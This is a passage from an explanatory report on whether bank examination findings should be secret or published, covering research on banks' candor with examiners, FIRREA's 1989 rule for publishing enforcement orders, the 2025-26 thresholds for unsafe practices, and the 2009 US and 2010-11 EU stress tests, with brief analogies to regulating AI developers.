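But a bank that understates its losses in a public filing may still have told its examiners everything at the first meeting. The candor argument depends on whether the banker pointed out the loss or the examiner found it, which Gunther and Moore could not observe. Some of the errors may also have been unintentional. *Financial statements and reality*, which also analyzed call report revisions, found that banks with new difficulties often significantly underreport them, "intentionally or not". Underreporting is probably more extensive than the revisions suggest,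 since banks can put an examiner's findings into the next report without correcting the last one, and 1996 to 1998 were calm years for banking. Leuz (2020) and co-authors found that banks recognized loan losses later than markets expected them to during the financial crisis, and they attribute much of the delay to the banks' reporting incentives.

Investors can see a larger provision in Larkmoor's accounts, so part of the market reaction m occurs even when examination results are secret. If that part is $2 million, Larkmoor compares a cost of $5 million for admitting the problem with $6 million for hiding it, and still admits it.

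### What examiners know that investors do not

If banks confide in examiners, examiners should know things that investors don't. Several studies have tested this by checking whether secret ratings are related to later changes in the prices of bank shares and bonds.

Berger and Davies (1998), in *The information content of bank examinations*, used an event study to compare share price movements around examinations in which the secret rating improved, worsened or stayed the same. Only downgrades had a consistently strong effect, which was negative. In a 1994 version based on shares traded on major exchanges from 1985 to 1989, Berger and Davies considered two ways the secret information could reach prices, illegal insider trading and financial statements published after the examination. They found some evidence that investors learned it from the financial statements, which fits the pattern of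 corrections in the call reports.

DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, separated what only examiners knew from what anyone could have worked out. They used public accounts to predict the ratings of 1,079 national banks, and the prediction matched the actual rating 79 percent of the time. They treated the difference between the actual and expected rating as the examiners' private information. Suppose Larkmoor's accounts imply a 10 percent chance of a 1, a 60 percent chance of a 2 and a 30 percent chance of a 3, for an expected rating of 2.2. If examiners give it a 3, the private information is +0.8, which is bad news.

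They then tested whether this private information was related to changes in the risk premium, the extra interest that investors demanded, on bonds issued by 61 parent companies between 1989 and 1995. Bad news was associated with a higher premium in the same quarter. Good news had no significant effect, presumably because managers had already announced it. Investors took several more months to respond fully to what the examiners had found. The premium could have fallen on bad news instead, because investors who learn of a problem might expect the supervisor to force the bank to fix it, which would make its bonds safer.

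Examiners do not always know more, however. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) compared supervisors' ratings of large bank holding companies with share prices, bond ratings and other market indicators. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other forecast changes in a company's condition. But unless supervisors had recently inspected a company on site, their assessments were generally worse than stock and bond market indicators at predicting its future performance.

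So examiners who have just visited a bank learn bad news that investors don't have. The candor argument depends on this, since secrecy would protect little if examiners knew only what was public. But it doesn't prove that secrecy makes banks more candid, because examiners may have found the bad news in loan files that the bank had to show them. None of these studies compares secret examinations with published ones.

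### How quickly findings go stale

In the New York Fed's *Economic Policy Review* (1999), Hirtle and Lopez estimated how long the private part of an examination rating remains useful. They used ratings from full examinations between 1989 and 1995 and measured how well the information from one examination reflected the bank's condition later. After one and a half to three years, the information was no longer useful. It lost its usefulness faster in years when the banking industry was in difficulty, and significantly faster at troubled banks than at healthy ones.

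Ratings may become outdated even sooner as predictors of bank failure. Hirtle and Lopez cite research by Cole and Gunther covering 1986 to 1992, in which a model that used public financial data predicted failure better than a bank's last rating once that rating was more than one or two quarters old.

These results suggest a compromise, which is to publish examination reports after a delay. If Larkmoor knew that its report would come out after three years, it could expect a much smaller market reaction m, because the report would by then tell depositors little about its current condition. The reaction would perhaps fall below the $4 million at which Larkmoor starts to hide things. The OCC's proposed wait of 25 years looks very cautious by comparison. Still, an old report could embarrass managers who are still in their jobs or help a shareholder to sue, so banks would have some reason to keep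 quiet. Investors would also most want to read a troubled bank's report while it is current, and that report becomes outdated soonest.

### The shortage of direct tests

Few studies directly test whether secrecy makes banks more candid by comparing what they tell examiners when findings are secret and when findings are public. Mehran and Spatt's CLS Blue Sky Blog article describes little research on the costs and benefits of publishing more examination information, and the work it cites on candor is Prescott's theory. They add that outside researchers can't assess how much examinations contribute to stability because only the agencies' staff can see the ratings.

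Leaks are the nearest thing to an experiment that Mehran and Spatt offer. One in 2024 indicated that 11 of 22 large banks had a rating of 3 for operational risk and governance, and another in October 2023 concerned regional banks. Neither disturbed the markets or caused a run, and they conclude that the danger of runs is probably a myth. Two leaks are weak evidence for that, and they provide no evidence about candor because the banks had already spoken to their examiners believing the findings would stay secret.

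The OCC and FDIC could produce better evidence if they adopt their 2026 proposals to let banks share findings with more people. Their staff could check whether banks that expect to show a report to a merger partner volunteer fewer problems beforehand, and whether examiners later find more problems that those banks had not mentioned. Sharing a report with a few people under a confidentiality agreement is a much smaller disclosure than publishing it, so finding no change would not prove that publication is harmless. If banks volunteered less even with so few readers, that would strongly support the candor argument.

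## Public orders and private agreements in US bank enforcement

Since 1989, US law has required bank supervisors to publish their formal orders against banks, while their milder actions have stayed secret. Because the rule changed on a known date, economists can compare what supervisors, depositors and banks did before and after the change. The comparison provides evidence of how supervisors behave once outsiders can watch them, though it doesn't settle the argument about candor.

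### From board resolutions to consent orders

Supervisors usually start with the mildest action that might work, which is why Larkmoor received MRAs first, then an informal action and finally a consent order. The FDIC's *Informal Actions* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, describes the two informal actions the agency uses most. A board resolution is a commitment that the bank's directors adopt, often at the FDIC's request. A memorandum of understanding is an agreement that the bank and the FDIC both sign, which the agency prefers when the bank seems to need a more structured program. Neither is public, and the FDIC can't enforce either in court.

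The OCC's manual *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), revised in August, marks each type of action as public or not public. The table lists the main types and adds the FDIC's board resolution. Larkmoor's informal action was a notice of deficiency.

| Action | Public? | What can happen if the bank doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | No | The FDIC may seek a memorandum or a formal action |
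| Memorandum of understanding | No | The breach is evidence that the bank needs a formal action |
| Individual minimum capital ratio | No | The OCC may issue a capital directive, which is public |
| Notice of deficiency, which demands a safety and soundness plan | No | The OCC must issue a safety and soundness order, which is public |
| Formal agreement | Yes | Fines, but no enforcement by a court |
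| Cease-and-desist order, called a consent order if the bank's board agrees to it | Yes | Fines and court enforcement; a willful violation is grounds for closing the bank |
| Temporary cease-and-desist order | No, except for the notice of charges | Fines |

Fines are public too, but temporary orders are not, even though they are among the most urgent actions. The OCC can impose one immediately if a bank might become insolvent before a hearing is over. Keeping the order secret may not achieve much, because the OCC typically posts the notice of charges on its website, and a worried depositor could learn enough from that.

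### The 1989 publication rule

Congress gave supervisors the power to issue these orders in 1966, and the agencies generally kept them secret until 1989. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) traces the move to disclosure to the bank failures of the 1980s. William Isaac, then chairman of the FDIC, wanted depositors and investors to do more of the monitoring. Continental Illinois failed in 1984, costing the FDIC $1.1 billion, and the next year the agency proposed publishing its enforcement actions. Banks objected that publication would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the proposal, and it stalled.

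In August 1989, Congress responded to a wave of failures among savings and loan associations by passing the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). Section 913 required each banking agency to publish "any final order" from an enforcement proceeding, along with any later modification or termination.

Section 1818(u) of title 12 of the US Code now governs the publication of orders. An order is public once everyone has signed it, although according to the OCC, the section allows the agency to delay or withhold publication in exceptional circumstances. The OCC announces new orders in a monthly news release, so Larkmoor could tell its investors first and explain the order in its own words.

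### How the choice of action determines publicity

In both a memorandum of understanding and a formal agreement, the OCC and the bank sign a document that lists what the bank must do. But a bank that breaks a formal agreement can face fines, and because of that legal difference, formal agreements are public and memoranda are private. Operating agreements, another type of signed commitment, are public only if their text makes them explicitly enforceable under section 1818.

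Supervisors therefore have some control over publicity. The FDIC tells its staff to consider the bank's ratings, its managers' commitment to fixing problems, whether violations were willful, and about eight other criteria. Publicity is not among them, but the last is any other circumstance that staff think relevant, so an examiner who fears a run can choose a memorandum. The bank would nearly always prefer a memorandum too. This isn't necessarily bad for the public, because the threat of a published order gives a bank a reason to honor a memorandum that no court would enforce. But a supervisor who wants to avoid an embarrassing announcement can often do so without breaking any rule.

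Under the OCC's manual, a private memorandum is generally not appropriate if the bank has engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice", a legal term, or in a substantive violation of law. But the OCC treats large banks more severely, so the same weakness might lead to a public order at a large bank and a private memorandum at a small one. Depositors therefore can't conclude that a small bank without a public order is better run than a large bank with one.

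Private actions sometimes come to light through a company's own filings. A bank may not reveal that an informal action exists, but the OCC says this ban is not meant to override a separate legal duty of the bank or its holding company to disclose it, as long as the bank follows the OCC's disclosure procedure. If the OCC privately set a higher minimum capital ratio for a bank with outside shareholders, and the bank stopped paying dividends to reach it, the bank's lawyers might decide that announcing this without giving the reason would mislead shareholders. A family-owned bank in the same position would have no outside shareholders to inform, so its depositors would probably never find out.

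### Supervisors after publication began

To study the effect of FIRREA, Kleymenova and Tomy needed to know which banks had been under secret orders before 1989. They requested the documents several times under the Freedom of Information Act, without success, so they used published terminations instead. If a supervisor issued a secret order in 1987 and ended it in 1990, FIRREA required the supervisor to publish the termination, which named the bank and gave the date of the original order. A commercial database contained 193 such terminations. A summary by the business school Chicago Booth reports that for a 2020 draft they also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 at the National Archives.

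The 2019 draft covers 1,105 commercial banks that received a severe order between 1985 and 1997, and 920 similar banks that did not. One of its models estimates the hazard of an order, which is the chance that a bank receives its first order this quarter, given that it has not had one so far:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that all banks share, and the x's are bank characteristics such as size, capital and profitability, plus a variable that equals 1 after FIRREA and 0 before it. That variable's estimated coefficient was 1.61. Since e^1.61 is about 5, a bank in a given condition was about five times as likely to receive an order once orders were public.

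Supervisors also began to rely more on figures in banks' public accounts. The table compares a bank at the 75th percentile of each measure with one at the 25th. A value of 1 means the two were equally likely to receive an order.

| Measure | Before FIRREA | After FIRREA |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Nonperforming assets (mainly loans in default) | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Return on assets | About 1 | 0.76 |

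Before 1989, a bank with plenty of capital was about as likely to receive an order as one with little, but afterwards it was roughly half as likely. The estimates are somewhat fragile, though. In the 2020 draft, the figures for nonperforming assets were 1.48 and 1.75, only half as large a change.

An order based on published figures is easier to defend if the bank or a reporter challenges it. But examiners are most useful when they find bad news that isn't in the accounts, as DeYoung and colleagues showed for bond investors. If publication leads examiners to act mainly on public information, the public learns less from each order. An AI auditor who expects to defend a published finding could similarly rely on benchmark scores and leave out a well-founded suspicion about how managers treat safety warnings.

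After FIRREA, the orders were 46 percent longer and took another 5.5 years of education to understand, according to Chicago Booth. They also contained more boilerplate, so the extra words did not necessarily add information.

Kleymenova and Tomy attribute these changes largely to supervisors' concern for their reputations. To test this, they compared counties by the number of newspapers relative to population, expecting larger changes where more people were likely to read about an order. In the 2020 draft, supervisors became 40 percent more likely to issue orders in counties with high newspaper circulation, and intervened 31 percent faster. *Observing Enforcement* (2021), a later version of the study, still reports more orders, earlier intervention and more reliance on publicly available figures, with stronger results where newspapers circulated more widely.

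### The savings-and-loan crisis as a rival explanation

FIRREA also raised the fines that supervisors could impose, and Congress passed it during a crisis. For both reasons, supervisors would probably have issued more orders in the early 1990s even if they could have kept them secret.

Kleymenova and Tomy found similar results when they used 1994 to mid-1998 instead of the years just after the law. The increase also remained after they adjusted for each bank's distance from its supervisor's offices and for how lenient its state supervisor was. The 2021 version adds checks for the crisis and for competition from savings institutions. But in 2019 they conceded that they could not completely rule out the effect of supervisors' greater resources.

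They argued that extra resources would not explain why supervisors relied more on published figures. Another law, passed by Congress in 1991, might explain it. The law created prompt corrective action, a set of rules under which supervisors must restrict a bank once its capital falls below fixed levels. These rules would make orders depend more on capital ratios whether or not anyone published them, and the sample includes orders of this type. Using only the years from 1994 doesn't rule this out, because the 1991 law was in force throughout that period.

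The newspaper results are harder to attribute to other causes. The 1991 law and FIRREA's larger fines applied in every county, whereas exposure to the press varied. Counties with many newspapers may have differed in other ways, such as having wealthier or better-organized depositors, but those differences would produce the same pattern only if they began to matter more in 1989. So publicity probably made supervisors act sooner and more often, though by much less than the fivefold increase suggests.

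The method of finding secret orders also inflates that increase. An order that ran from 1985 to 1988 left no public termination, so it is missing from the data, which therefore undercount secret orders. Kleymenova and Tomy limited the problem by going back only four years before the law, since orders typically last two to four years.

### Depositors, banks and local economies

Depositors reacted to published orders. In the 2019 draft, total deposits fell by 3.2 to 7 percent more after a public order than after a secret one, depending on which banks the economists compared. They also found that during the period when orders were published, uninsured deposits at banks under an order fell by 24.9 percent and insured deposits by 15 percent over about three years, relative to similar banks without an order.

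Insured depositors had little to fear, so banks were probably shrinking partly by choice or because the order restricted their growth. The gap of about 10 percentage points between the two figures is a better but still rough guide to how many uninsured depositors left because they were worried. That is a substantial loss of funding, but three years gives a bank time to replace it. Larkmoor would have to pay more for new deposits. Banks with published orders paid about 0.083 percentage points more on core deposits than unaffected banks did.

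Local newspapers covered only about a tenth of the orders. Uninsured deposits were much lower at banks whose orders made the news, but this comparison could not adjust for lasting differences between banks, and reporters may have chosen to cover the worst cases.

Banks' finances improved more after public orders than after secret ones. Kleymenova and Tomy compared banks of similar size in the same state and found that, after public orders, nonperforming assets fell by 0.7 percentage points of total assets more, and capital ratios rose by 0.4 points more. However, Chicago Booth reports that the 2020 draft of their paper found that banks with public orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks with secret ones, and failed nearly nine months earlier. The 2021 version also concludes that banks with public orders failed sooner, despite their better capital and assets.

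Publication may have driven depositors away and destroyed banks that could have recovered. Or it may have ended regulators' tolerance of hopeless banks, which would otherwise have kept losing money at the insurance fund's expense. Correia and colleagues found that failing banks were nearly always weak beforehand, which favors the second interpretation but doesn't rule out the first for any particular bank.

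Missing orders may also explain part of the difference in failures. If a bank received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988, its supervisor had no order left to terminate after FIRREA. Most of the secret orders in the sample therefore come from banks that survived at least until late 1989, which makes banks under secret orders look less likely to fail than they were. The orders from the National Archives should reduce this bias, but they cover only 1983 and 1984.

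Severe orders can also hurt the surrounding economy. Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues (2014), in *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions*, studied orders against banks that operated in a single local market. Because a weak local economy can get a bank into trouble, they used instrumental variables, a statistical technique, to isolate the effect of the orders on the economy. They found that orders temporarily reduced growth in personal income and the number of businesses in the county, and raised unemployment. They link these effects to a fall in bank lending.

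Enforcement can reduce lending, but publishing the orders isn't necessarily the cause. An order that restricts a bank's growth would reduce its lending even if nobody outside the bank knew about it. Kleymenova and Tomy found no significant difference in lending between banks with secret orders and banks with public ones, which suggests that the orders' demands reduce lending more than the publicity does.

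### Higher thresholds since 2025

In the past year or so, all three federal agencies have raised the standard for criticizing a bank. The OCC and FDIC proposed a joint rule in October 2025 that took effect on November 2, 2026. It defines an unsafe or unsound practice, a common ground for a cease-and-desist order (Federal Register, 2026). The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Some courts had used a looser 1966 definition, which covered conduct whose "possible consequences" were abnormal risk or loss.

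Examiners can issue an MRA if they could reasonably expect such harm, or if the bank has violated a banking law. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC's summary of the rule, stresses that "likely" means more than merely possible. If examiners could reasonably expect harm but don't think it likely, and the bank has not violated the law, they can issue a secret MRA but have no unsafe practice on which to base a public order. So the agencies can publish fewer orders without any change to the law on publication.

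These definitions limit harm to damage to a bank's finances. As Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) points out, that covers every CAMELS component except management. The examiners' complaint that Larkmoor's managers poorly understood their loans would no longer support a consent order unless the OCC could show that material losses were likely. The two violations of law might still support an order if they were substantive.

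The OCC suggests a private notice of deficiency for serious information security weaknesses that are unlikely to cause material financial harm. If regulators applied this threshold to AI developers, they would keep many serious findings out of published orders, because a dangerous model could mainly harm other people and leave the developer's finances intact.

Opponents of the rule argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that the opponents had not demonstrated this link, and that it didn't match the agencies' own experience. But outsiders would have struggled to demonstrate it, because they can't see which banks received MRAs about procedures and later got into financial trouble. The agencies have the records to test the claim, and publishing an anonymized analysis would have been a better answer.

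The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). It released its first statement of the new principles on November 18, 2025 (Community Banking Connections, *DC Updates*, 2026). An April version by two senior Federal Reserve officials, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), allowed a matter requiring attention (MRA) on safety grounds if a weakness had done significant harm or created a significant probability of it. For an enforcement action, both the probability and the harm had to be "abnormal", defined as substantially higher than normal or significant. The Federal Reserve issued another update on September 24.

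The April statement also gave banks a direct incentive to be candid. If a bank found a serious weakness itself and promptly began a reasonable repair, supervisors would normally record a nonbinding observation instead of an MRA. In the earlier calculation, this lowers c, the cost of admitting a problem. If c fell from $3 million to below $1 million, Larkmoor would admit the problem even with publication and only a 50 percent chance of detection. Lenient treatment of self-reported problems can therefore encourage some of the candor that supervisors expect secrecy to produce, though it could also let a bank escape a binding demand by confessing just before examiners arrive.

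The Federal Reserve also reviewed every outstanding MRA. Bowman (2026), its vice chair for supervision, told a House committee in June that many of them cited flaws in procedures or documentation rather than threats to a bank's safety. Supervisors then closed or downgraded "a number of" them, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*.

Orders may also end sooner, because the OCC (2026) now terminates one when the bank has met its essential requirements, even if minor ones remain unmet. The OCC has also deleted the part of its manual on banks with persistent weaknesses. Terminations are public, so investors should read them a little more cautiously than before. Examiners must also close an MRA once they have confirmed that a fix works, without waiting to see whether it lasts.

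In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap the new limits on bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so the agencies may have to defend the limits at hearings.

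## The 2009 US stress test

In May 2009, US supervisors named the 19 largest bank holding companies and published how much each could lose in a deep recession. A year later, John Dugan, who then headed the OCC, credited the exercise with much of the recovery in confidence in large banks. But in *The Stress Test Program One Year Later* (2010), he argued that supervisors should rarely publish such results again, because in 2009 the Treasury had stood ready to supply capital to any bank whose results showed it needed more.

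### One recession for 19 companies

The Treasury announced the test on February 10, 2009, when investors could not tell how much the banks would lose on mortgages and some expected the government to nationalize the weakest. The Federal Reserve explained the method in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), published on April 24. The test, called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), covered every US bank holding company with more than $100 billion in assets. These companies held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans.

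Supervisors gave the companies two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. The baseline averaged the professional forecasts of February 2009. In the "more adverse" scenario, house prices fell 22 percent in 2009 and another 7 percent in 2010, and unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010. Based on forecasters' past errors, the Federal Reserve estimated a roughly 10 percent chance of unemployment that high.

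Each company then estimated its losses and income. Supervisors supplied loss ranges, such as 21 to 28 percent on subprime mortgages over two years in the adverse scenario, and a company needed evidence to depart from them. More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists compared the estimates across companies, checked them against their own models and decided the final figures. They still relied on the companies' data. *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009), by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bailout for Congress, points out that nobody checked whether a bank really held the mortgages it reported.

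To avoid a shortfall, a company had to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and broader "tier 1" capital of at least 6 percent. Regions Financial, for example, started with $7.6 billion of common equity. Supervisors projected $9.2 billion of losses and $3.3 billion of income and other resources, which would leave $1.7 billion. Four percent of its risk-weighted assets was about $4.7 billion, so it was about $3 billion short. (The official figure, after taxes, dividends and other adjustments, was $2.9 billion.)

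### The argument over publication

Two weeks before the planned release, the agencies still disagreed about what to publish. The Treasury wanted broad disclosure, while the OCC and some other regulators wanted to reveal few details, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Bank regulators clash over endgame of US banks' stress tests*. Investors might not believe the test if every bank passed, but investors and customers might abandon any bank that failed. One official thought that investors might wait little more than six minutes before doing so, although a weak bank would have six months to raise capital.

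Keeping the results secret would not have been easy either. International Business Times reported that officials asked banks not to discuss the tests in their quarterly earnings reports. The officials worried that banks with good results would announce them and that investors would then press the other banks to disclose theirs. The ban on advertising good CAMELS ratings prevents the same problem in ordinary examinations.

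Keith Hennessey, a former White House adviser, considered the decision a close call. He feared that a healthy bank ranked near the bottom could suffer a run, and that investors would put too much faith in imperfect estimates. He still favored publication because he thought a run was unlikely and doubted that officials could protect weak banks by staying silent while strong ones boasted. In *Stress Tests Touch Off Debate on Disclosure*, Sloan quoted the consultant Karen Shaw Petrou, who thought that earlier openness would have let the market discover the banks' problems for itself. Some people were already calling for supervisors to publish CAMELS ratings too.

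On April 24 officials privately gave the companies preliminary results but had not decided how much to tell the public, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal officials privately issue banks’ ‘stress tests’ results*. By April 30 they were leaning toward naming individual banks, according to a CNBC story relayed by the blog Calculated Risk (2009). They then postponed the release from May 4 to May 7. Analysts told The Washington Times (2009) that regulators were unsure how to explain the results and worried about the market's reaction.

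Meanwhile the results leaked, and by early that week the press had reported that ten companies needed capital and how much some of them needed. Federal Reserve officials told the Congressional Oversight Panel that some of these figures were preliminary. When the official figures differed, many commentators concluded that the banks had used the delay to negotiate. The officials said this conclusion was mistaken, but the panel could not tell whether the figures had changed after the banks saw them. The two weeks of private discussion therefore made the results somewhat less credible.

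### A shortfall of $74.6 billion

The results paper, also called *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), explained that the Federal Reserve departed from its usual secrecy because it believed greater clarity would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. In the adverse scenario, the 19 companies would lose $599 billion over two years. Their loss rate on loans would be 9.1 percent, higher than that of US commercial banks in any two years since 1920, including the Depression.

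Nine companies needed no more capital. The other ten had needed another $185.0 billion at the end of 2008, but by May supervisors had credited them with $110.4 billion from asset sales, share conversions and first-quarter earnings. That left an official shortfall of $74.6 billion, including $33.9 billion at Bank of America, $13.7 billion at Wells Fargo and $11.5 billion at the car lender GMAC.

Most of the reduction came from Citigroup, whose shortfall dropped from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion. The largest part of that drop came from a planned exchange of preferred shares for common ones, which brought in no new government money but gave the Treasury 36 percent of the company. Nearly all the companies had enough total tier 1 capital and were short only of common equity, so they could fill much of the gap by converting capital they already had.

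By early June, the 19 companies had raised or announced $48.2 billion in new debt and equity, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel. That total includes companies that had no shortfall, so it can't simply be subtracted from the $74.6 billion shortfall. Dugan recalled that the companies with shortfalls raised common equity "remarkably quickly", to the surprise of policymakers.

Two outside experts hired by the panel judged the test reasonable and conservative. They also found that nobody outside the agencies could replicate it, because the agencies had not published enough detail about how they applied their models and judgment. The agencies also did not publish the baseline results. By the time the panel reported in June, unemployment had reached 9.4 percent and looked likely to average more than the 8.9 percent that the adverse scenario assumed for 2009. The panel recommended repeating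 the test if the average did exceed that figure.

Dugan replied that the loss rates mattered more than the unemployment rate. The agencies had not derived those rates directly from the scenario, and he considered them close to the limit of what was plausible. At the eight companies whose main bank supervisor was the OCC, first-year losses were far below half the two-year projection.

### What investors had already guessed

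*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) used an event study to examine whether the stress test gave investors new information. The three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. A journal published a version of the study in 2014.

They examined four events. The first was the announcement on February 10. The second, which they call the clarification, ran from February 23 to 25. In those three days the Treasury set out the terms on which it would supply capital, and Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalize banks when it "just isn't necessary". The third was the publication of the methodology, and the fourth was the publication of the results.

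They excluded GMAC, which had no publicly traded shares, leaving nine companies that turned out to have capital gaps and nine that did not. They measured abnormal returns against a financial stock index, using the year before the crisis as the norm, and added them up over three trading days around each event. The table shows the averages, along with those from a later study, *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, 2020).

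| Event | Peristiani and colleagues: gap | Peristiani and colleagues: no gap | Sahin and colleagues: gap | Sahin and colleagues: no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | −1.2% | −1.3% | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| Clarification | +24.6% | +1.9% | +31.6% | +10.7% |
| Methodology | −3.9% | +3.2% | −3.3% | +4.0% |
| Results | +12.8% | +3.1% | +17.3% | +11.3% |

In February nobody outside the government knew which companies would have capital gaps. Yet the companies later found to have them gained far more from the clarification than the others did, presumably because investors already suspected these companies were at risk of nationalization. So investors had largely worked out which companies were short of capital.

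It is odd at first sight that these companies' shares also rose when the results confirmed the gaps. But the total was only $75 billion, while forecasts had ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion. To test whether the size of each gap was news, Peristiani and colleagues needed a measure of what investors had expected. They used each company's abnormal return in February, reasoning that the companies that gained most from the clarification were those with the largest expected gaps. They then estimated

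return on results = a + b × (gap ÷ assets) + c × (return on clarification)

In the regression without the February return, the size of the gap had no significant relationship with a company's return when the results came out in May. When the regression included the February return, a gap larger by 0.1 percent of assets was associated with a May return about 1.1 percentage points lower. Of two companies with the same February return, one with a gap of 1.5 percent of assets would be expected to do about 11 percentage points worse in May than one with a gap of 0.5 percent.

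KeyCorp and Fifth Third, two regional banks, illustrate the pattern. KeyCorp's gap was 1.8 percent of its assets, the largest share among the listed companies, and Sahin and colleagues estimated that its shares had an abnormal return of −0.9 percent. Fifth Third's gap was half as large relative to assets, and its shares gained 57 percent.

This is suggestive evidence from only 18 companies. The estimate of b shrinks by about 40 percent and becomes less certain when the equation also includes whether a company had a gap at all. The February return may measure fragility as well as expectations, since shares in a company close to failure tend to jump on any good news.

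### Why credit default swaps matter

The clarification included both the Treasury's terms and Bernanke's assurance, and share prices alone can't show which one mattered. The Treasury's terms set the price at which its investment would convert into common shares, which determined how much existing shareholders' stakes would shrink. Bernanke's assurance mattered to shareholders and also to bondholders, who might have lost money if the government had taken over a bank.

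Peristiani and colleagues therefore looked at credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The yearly price of this protection is called the spread. Spreads for companies with gaps fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to spreads for companies without them, depending on the market index used. Spreads should have changed little if investors had cared only about the conversion terms, so the economists conclude that at least part of the February gain came from relief about nationalization.

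But bondholders also benefit when the Treasury promises capital, because new shareholders' money absorbs losses before theirs does. The fall in spreads shows that creditors felt safer, but not whether Bernanke or the Treasury reassured them. When the results came out in May, the spreads of companies with capital shortfalls fell by a further 0.59 points relative to the others, so creditors evidently did not treat a published shortfall as a reason to pull out.

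Sahin and colleagues found no significant change in CDS spreads in February. They had data for only ten companies and used a different type of CDS contract, one on which they would not expect nationalization to cause losses. In May, though, they found statistically significant falls in spreads at six of the ten companies, including a fall of 2 percentage points at Citigroup.

They also reassessed the share prices with a stricter test that allows for all 18 companies receiving the news on the same day. On this test, only the clarification had a statistically significant effect on average returns. Their estimates of the results' effect are as large as the earlier ones, but too uncertain to distinguish from chance. This weakens the claim that publication raised bank share prices in general. It doesn't refute the finding about the size of the gaps, because they tested average returns and did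 not repeat the regression behind that finding.

### Whether publication ended the panic

Dugan gave publication a large share of the credit, but he also recalled that the test made things worse at first. Investors waited almost three months to hear which banks would survive, while officials said little to calm them, and during that wait the stock market reached its lowest point of the crisis. Consistent with this, Sahin and colleagues estimate that the tested companies' shares became much more sensitive to market movements after the announcement, then somewhat less so after the results. Peristiani and colleagues recommend making clear beforehand how the results will be used. An AI regulator could announce, before an audit begins, whether a bad result would lead to a repair, a delayed release or a ban.

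The companies also had a government backstop. On the day the test was announced, the Treasury said it would supply capital to those that could not raise it privately. Regulators said that none of the 19 would be allowed to fold, according to the Washington Examiner's *Public scrutiny blunted bank stress tests* (2009). An investor who read on May 7 that Regions needed another $2.5 billion in capital therefore had little reason to expect it to fail. Dugan thought that naming individual companies without this source of capital would have been "very risky and very possibly counterproductive". He was not a neutral judge, because his agency had opposed detailed disclosure before the release, but he said this after seeing publication succeed.

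The fifty next-largest listed banks provide a rough comparison. They could also apply for the Treasury's capital, but they were not in the test and had no explicit promise of survival. Their shares did not gain from the clarification and soon fell behind those of the tested companies. This suggests access to capital was not enough to reassure investors, although these banks also had growing problems with commercial property loans.

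Starting in October 2008, the Treasury put capital into hundreds of banks without a review of their losses comparable to the stress test. Dugan said this first wave brought only temporary stability. Investors may have needed to know how large the losses could be before they would trust the government's money to cover them.

The backstop and Bernanke's assurance can't easily explain why some companies' shares did so much better than others' in May, since both had been public for ten weeks. The size of the companies' capital gaps is a better explanation, so publication probably did inform investors. It is harder to establish whether publication also calmed them, because the news was better than they expected. Hennessey suspected that officials waited until they saw good results before letting it be known that they would publish them.

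All 19 companies in the 2009 test had a backstop, so event studies of the test cannot show what would have happened if supervisors had published the same shortfalls without one. Europe's later tests are closer to that case because they had no common backstop.

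## The European stress tests since 2010

European supervisors published their first stress test results for named banks in July 2010, partly because investors had responded well to the US test a year earlier. Very few banks failed, and several of those that passed needed a government rescue later.

### Seven fails in 2010 and eight in 2011

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors ran a test in 2009 but announced only that all 22 banks had passed, without naming them. Its 2010 test covered 91 banks, which held 65 percent of the EU's banking assets. In the worst scenario, they would lose €565.9 billion over two years, according to *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests* (Ellahie, 2012). A bank failed if its tier 1 capital fell below 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced the committee in January 2011 and tested 90 banks that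 year. It lowered the threshold to 5 percent but used a stricter definition of capital.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks below the threshold | Combined shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| 2011, before new capital | 90 | 20 | €26.8 billion |
| 2011, after new capital | 90 | 8 | About €2.5 billion |

The new capital in the table is money that banks had raised, or governments had promised, by the end of April 2011. Helaba, a German bank, withdrew from the 2011 test because it disagreed with the EBA about whether its hybrid capital, which has features of both debt and shares, should count.

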